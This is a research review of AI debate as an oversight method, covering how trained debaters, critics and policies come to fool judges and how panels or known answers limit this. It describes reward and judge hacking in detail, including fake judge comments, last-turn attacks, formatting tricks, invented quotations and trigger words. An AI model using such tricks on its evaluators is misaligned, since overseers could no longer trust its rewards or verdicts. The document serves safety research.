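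They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose each paper doubles the odds that the new agent is safe. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would bring the chance of scheming down to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence either way, the chance of scheming is about 5%. Every paper may be correct about its own results, so a judge could approve all ten and still underestimate the risk by a factor of 50.

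Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate has no good way to recombine such findings. Debate usually breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if the parts are true. In a safety assessment, each part is a probability, and how to combine them depends on how their errors are related. The AI agents may share training data, the human reviewers may share biases, and the papers may share methods. Groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, so checking pairs isn't enough. The dependence can also change suddenly. If the new agent learns to interfere with its own training, all the papers that ruled this out will be wrong at once.

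Prover-estimator debate comes closest to handling an error that all the judges share, because the estimator has to specify how the subclaims depend on one another. But each debate ends with a verdict on a single leaf, which gives little evidence of whether the estimator got that dependence right.

Splitting a claim may also leave questions on which experts disagree. One example from Bowkis and colleagues is how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to whether the next agent is scheming. A model organism is an AI model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. Current protocols assume that one person can answer each such question clearly and correctly. Splitting is still useful if the smaller questions are easier than the original one, but nobody knows how often they are in safety research.

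Agreement among experts doesn't guarantee that they are right either. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. A panel of them would probably have voted for it, and a larger claim tree would have contained many leaves that depended on it. Experiments and a new theory eventually corrected the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues worry that safety research won't have time for such a correction, because developers might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

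### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to have fewer findings to combine. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could regularly condense a large body of research into a few new studies, designed to be as informative as possible. A second agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The accuracy of its predictions would determine the studies' score. People would then have much less to check. If the original papers share a false assumption, condensed studies that reproduce their conclusions will score well and still be wrong, but a reviewer may find it easier to spot the assumption in three studies than in three hundred.

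Choosing a few key papers would also simplify the task, but the result would depend heavily on the judgment of the agent that chooses them. Bowkis and colleagues also point to Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each claim depends on others. Safety engineers have proposed using these networks to map related evidence. The networks make dependencies explicit, but only those that someone has thought of.

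Bowkis and colleagues propose testing new debate protocols on questions that experts can judge but non-experts can't. The experts' answers would show whether a protocol helps non-experts combine related evidence. The researchers also suggest using completed research projects that are too recent for the AI agents to have seen in training, and testing whether agents can predict sets of correlated events.

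None of the protocols published since then appears to solve the problem. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person accepts a single AI adviser's answer only on the basis of checks it has passed, and each check has a limited chance of passing a false claim. This avoids having to choose a distribution, but the limit has to hold even for claims that exploit a bias most people share.

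The debate protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 treats the judges' verdicts on the leaves as correct by definition, so its guarantee does not cover errors the judges share. It also requires a rule that gives the right conclusion whenever every subclaim has the right yes-or-no answer. Such a rule cannot account for correlated probabilities unless the debaters state the dependence as a separate claim.

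A debate can sometimes get round an error that all its judges share. In their example, a claim needs the support of 50 out of 99 papers. If Alice says that 66 support it, her argument can survive 16 mistakes, but not a faulty data set that 20 of those 66 papers share. She could add the claim that no data set underlies more than 16 of the papers, which Bob could challenge like any other claim. This would deal with shared data sets, but not with a dependence that neither debater has noticed.

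## Do the remedies hold when debaters are trained to win?

Training changes which of a judge's mistakes matter. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, each answer is given a reward, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. Suppose a judge accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, and the model uses the phrase once in 10,000 answers. The flaw would barely affect the judge's results on a test of ordinary answers. But the judge rewards every answer that contains the phrase, so training makes the phrase more common, and eventually it may appear in every answer. The judge is no worse than before, but the answers it sees are no longer a fair sample, because training has favored the ones it misjudges.

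Judging mistakes do much less damage when the model can't trigger them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect judges and automatic checkers in training. In one, a model's score on competition mathematics rose from 5% to 72% with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, and to 76% with correct rewards. In another, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model ended up with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it, because honest answers earned more reward.

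The flaw a model exploits first depends on the model as well as the judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems against several AI judges. For each flaw, they multiplied how often the model produced the triggering text by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where the model exploited a flaw, it began with the one that had the highest product. The flaw whose triggering text the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. The model almost never produced the triggers by itself, so the researchers had to plant them in it beforehand. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where developers most want debate and where a trick is often the only answer that earns any reward.

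### Better answers from worse verdicts

A developer who uses debate to check an answer needs the verdict to be right, while one who uses it for training needs the answers to improve. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team explains that after training it would keep only the debater that answers the question and throw away the rest of the debate. It is even acceptable for the critic to lie, as long as the answers get better.

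Training depends mainly on the gap between how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, a gap of 70 points. A more persuasive critic then reduces these rates to 30% and 5%, a gap of 25 points. If 80% of the answers are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 88% to 43%. But a correct answer still earns six times as much reward as a wrong one on average, so the model can keep improving. In the simplest theory, which Gupta and Joshi describe, the speed of learning is proportional to the gap, so the model stops improving when the gap is zero and gets worse when it is negative.

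An experiment from July 2026 seems to have produced this pattern. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, to play both sides in debates about competition mathematics problems. In the two-turn version, a proposer wrote a solution and a critic responded. The four-turn version added a reply from the proposer and another response from the critic. A judge that received no training then decided whether the solution was correct. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, or another copy of Qwen. For comparison, the researchers also trained one proposer without a critic and another with rewards based on the true answers.

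Solutions became more accurate in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the true answers. With the Qwen judge, all the methods gave similar results, because that judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

The verdicts got worse at the same time. In the four-turn debates, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. It often agreed with the solution in its first turn and attacked it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The Qwen judge also began to reject more correct solutions, though more slowly.

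The solutions probably kept improving because a good one was still more likely to survive than a bad one. But if the critic could get every solution rejected, the proposer would have nothing to learn from. The researchers blame the rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejections and gave it the last word. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer shows that a criticism is baseless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

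These results come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the version without a critic. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* adds that the debaters could already solve most of these problems, and suggests that this is why the July team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. The limit left room for improvement but made the setting less realistic.

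### Choosing among 50 solutions

In the same month, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, tried a different form of optimisation that left the models' weights unchanged. For each question, the group collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500. After reading a critique and its rebuttal, a weaker judge gave the probability that the solution was correct.

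This allowed them to calculate what would happen if the proposer always submitted the best of n random solutions by the judge's score. Among N solutions, the one ranked k-th from the bottom has this chance of being chosen:

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions, the proposer has a 2% chance of presenting the judge's favourite when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. Raising n imitates training because it shifts the proposer towards solutions the judge prefers. The researchers could do the same for the critic by choosing the critiques that hurt the solution most.

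The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4-mini as one of the alternatives. The test had 28 questions covering programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy while raising the judge's approval. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Giving the proposer the same number of extra thinking tokens helped less. On the puzzles, the judge's score alone was already useful for choosing answers, but a critic and a rebuttal both improved the results. On the formal proofs, a critic helped but a rebuttal reduced accuracy, and extra thinking worked better than debate.

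Choosing the strongest critiques rather than ordinary ones made no clear difference to accuracy overall. It did help on five of the ten programming questions, where the better critics could find a case in which the program failed. One question asked how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposed solution used a wrong formula, which gives 6 for a centre with two points around it. The right number is 5 (one step out, one back, and three more on average). One critic also calculated 6 and reported a match, which left the judge 59% confident in the solution. Another reported a counterexample, and the judge's confidence fell to zero, even though that critic had wrongly calculated the number as 4.

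A follow-up in the comments on the Arcadia post found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques of a solution produced a large gain. Picking the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. This supports showing judges different debates on the same question instead of a single transcript.

### Why longer debates helped in one experiment and hurt in the other

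Both July experiments found that a critic could lead to more accurate solutions than a weak judge alone. Their results on how extra turns affect the judge conflict less than they seem to, because different sides spoke last, and in both experiments that side won more often than it should have. In the four-turn training runs, the critic spoke last, and the judge came to reject good solutions. In Arcadia's longer debates, the proposer spoke last, and the judge made the opposite error on the formal proofs, accepting more solutions while their accuracy fell.

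They also looked for different kinds of judge hacking. Arcadia's researchers looked for wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and a critic helps reduce these errors by making the judge more sceptical. The training experiment found correct solutions that the judge rejected, an error that too much scepticism produces. Arcadia mainly measured the accuracy of the chosen solutions, and by that measure the training experiment also succeeded.

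The form of optimisation probably matters as well. Picking from 50 critiques can only find behaviour that the model already shows fairly often. Arcadia's prompts also forbade the critic to concede, and the critic had only one turn, so it could not have agreed first and attacked later. Reinforcement learning can build up such a strategy over many steps and apply it to every question. Arcadia's researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect such tricks. The judges differed too, and no experiment has yet varied the turn order, the judge or the form of optimisation on its own.

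### Google DeepMind's trained debaters

The strongest evidence that debate protects a judge during training comes from Google DeepMind's study, published in August 2026. The debaters were versions of one model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The proposer solved competition mathematics problems, and the critic argued that the solution was wrong. The judge read each debate eight times. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

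| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the true answers. This gain was only two points, but debate also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. This difference matters more than the gain because, on a task without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there.

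Without a critic, the proposer learned to write comments that appeared to come from the judge or an opponent. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's own evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The critic prevented this, but it also tried to hack the judge by using bold type and capitals and by quibbling over the wording of the problems. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions had little effect, because the reward favoured attacking them.

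The result depended on limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* treats judge hacking as the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrain the players. The limit also has a drawback, since some real flaws take more than 150 words to explain.

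The comparison has some weaknesses. The debaters trained at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower training could explain part of the delay in hacking, but it less obviously explains the higher peak. The figures combine four debate runs and three baseline runs, and all the problems had answers that a program could check.

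Adding a rebuttal from the proposer helped a weakened judge but not the normal one. The team weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. This judge stayed more accurate with the rebuttal than without it, and the solutions were nearly as good as those from the normal judge with a single critique. The debaters also behaved worse with the weakened judge. The critic invented quotations, and the proposer responded with capitals and accusations.

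DeepMind's and Arcadia's results differ on whether the critic needs training. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, critics that stayed fixed while the proposer learned gave no improvement over the judge alone. One likely reason for the difference is that a proposer can learn to fool a fixed critic over a long training run, as it learns to fool a fixed judge. Choosing the best of 20 solutions is too weak a search to have this effect. Arcadia's researchers similarly suggest that a stronger critic may matter only once the proposer has started to exploit the debate.

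The DeepMind team also tried smaller steps without a critic, requiring the proposer to write its solution as short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster, perhaps because the formatting rules distracted the model from the mathematics. Nobody chose a disputed step and directed the judge to it, so this didn't test a claim tree, but it suggests that small steps alone don't protect a judge. The experiments described here added turns to a transcript without narrowing the dispute, and the small models trained on prover-estimator debate debated too poorly to test a larger tree.

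### Is a panel harder to fool than one judge?

No published experiment appears to have trained debaters against a panel of different judges. In the closest one, DeepMind had a single model judge each debate eight times. Without a critic, the proposer still learned to fool the judge, because repeated readings remove only the mistakes that vary from one reading to the next.

In theory, a panel should help against tricks that work on only some of its members. A trick that fools one judge in five gets a fifth of the full reward. An honest answer gets more, but on hard questions the model may not find one. GRPO, a common training method, compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If every other answer gets no reward, a trick that fools one judge in five is reinforced as strongly as one that fools all five. A majority vote would give no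 reward to a trick that fools one judge in five, but full reward to one that fools three.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) is the most direct test, though it did not involve debate. It trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics with four judges, which were three models from other developers and the model in training. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to produce empty reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

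This happened even though the reward gave dissenters extra weight. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the logarithms of the judges' probabilities. If three judges are 99% sure that an answer is right and the fourth gives it a 1% chance, the ordinary average is 75%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to only 31%. One firm dissenter could therefore have made a trick unattractive. But the judges were small models, and a panel of stronger ones might have included a firm dissenter.

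Earlier work on reward models reached a similar conclusion. A reward model is a judge trained on human preferences to score answers. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combined the scores of five reward models. Summaries chosen using five separately pretrained reward models beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87% for five that shared their pretraining and 85% for a single one. But some tricks raised the scores from all five. When the researchers trained an assistant on the combined score, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length.

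These reward models agreed on ordinary answers and had all learned a slight preference for certain features. Training pushed the answers far beyond anything in the preference data, and there the models all extended that preference in the same direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, as a panel of unbiased reward models grows, training on its average approaches the best possible result, but that if the models share a bias, training approaches the result that the bias favours.

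Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how quickly a search overcomes a panel. Suppose a model writes K answers and submits the one with the highest average score. The expected amount by which the panel overrates that answer, apart from any error that affects all K equally, is at most

√(2v ln K)

where v is the variance of the panel's average error. With equally variable judges, v is one judge's error variance divided by the effective number of votes. A panel worth n votes therefore has the same limit for K^n answers as one judge has for K. Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were worth about 1.5 votes, which implies an error correlation of about 0.56. The table shows how many answers a model could search before the limit reached that of one judge and 32 answers.

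| Judges | Error correlation of 0.56 | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 86 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 181 | About 1 million |
| 9 | 308 | About 35 trillion |
| Unlimited | 512 | Unlimited |

Independent judges would make the search enormously harder, but correlated judges only delay it. The formula also assumes that errors have no unusually long tail and that the model keeps drawing from the same distribution of answers. Training breaks the second assumption by making successful tricks more common, so a real panel may fail sooner than the table suggests.

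In Afrin and Shihab's own test, a model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. A panel of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than an average single judge, and overrated its choices less. No method of weighting the judges clearly beat a plain average. The model could solve only 3% of the problems, so the test is weak evidence about stronger models.

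### A better judge, or a few known answers

A developer could instead spend the same money on one stronger judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models against judges of different sizes and measured how often each judge came to accept wrong answers it should have caught. With the smallest trained model, a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 98% of these answers, one with 3 billion accepted 82%, and one with 7 billion accepted 37%. Size was not the only factor, since judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from two other families accepted 67% and 85%. A panel of those two and the largest Qwen judge might be easier to fool than the Qwen judge alone.

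A stronger judge doesn't end the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel to audit the judge rather than to set the reward. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the panel rejected 15% to 28% of the points the judge had newly credited, though this share did not grow during training.

Known answers helped more than extra judges in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment. When they went back to a single judge and showed it the correct answers to 1% of the training questions, accuracy fell only slightly instead of collapsing. With 10%, accuracy stayed stable. The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few known answers were enough. Raising the judge's confidence in an answer from 90% to 99% adds about 0.1 to the reward, whereas an answer the judge gives a one-in-a-million chance loses almost 14. Debaters could train on a similar mixture, provided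 the questions with known answers are similar enough to the others that the same tricks would work on both.

The evidence about panels applies only indirectly to debate, because none of these models faced an opponent. A critic can expose tricks, as DeepMind's critic did, or learn tricks of its own. In the July training runs, judges from two developers both came to reject correct solutions under harsh criticism, so a panel of the two might have made the same mistake. An easy first test would be to take debates that a trained critic won unfairly and show them to judges that had no part in its training.
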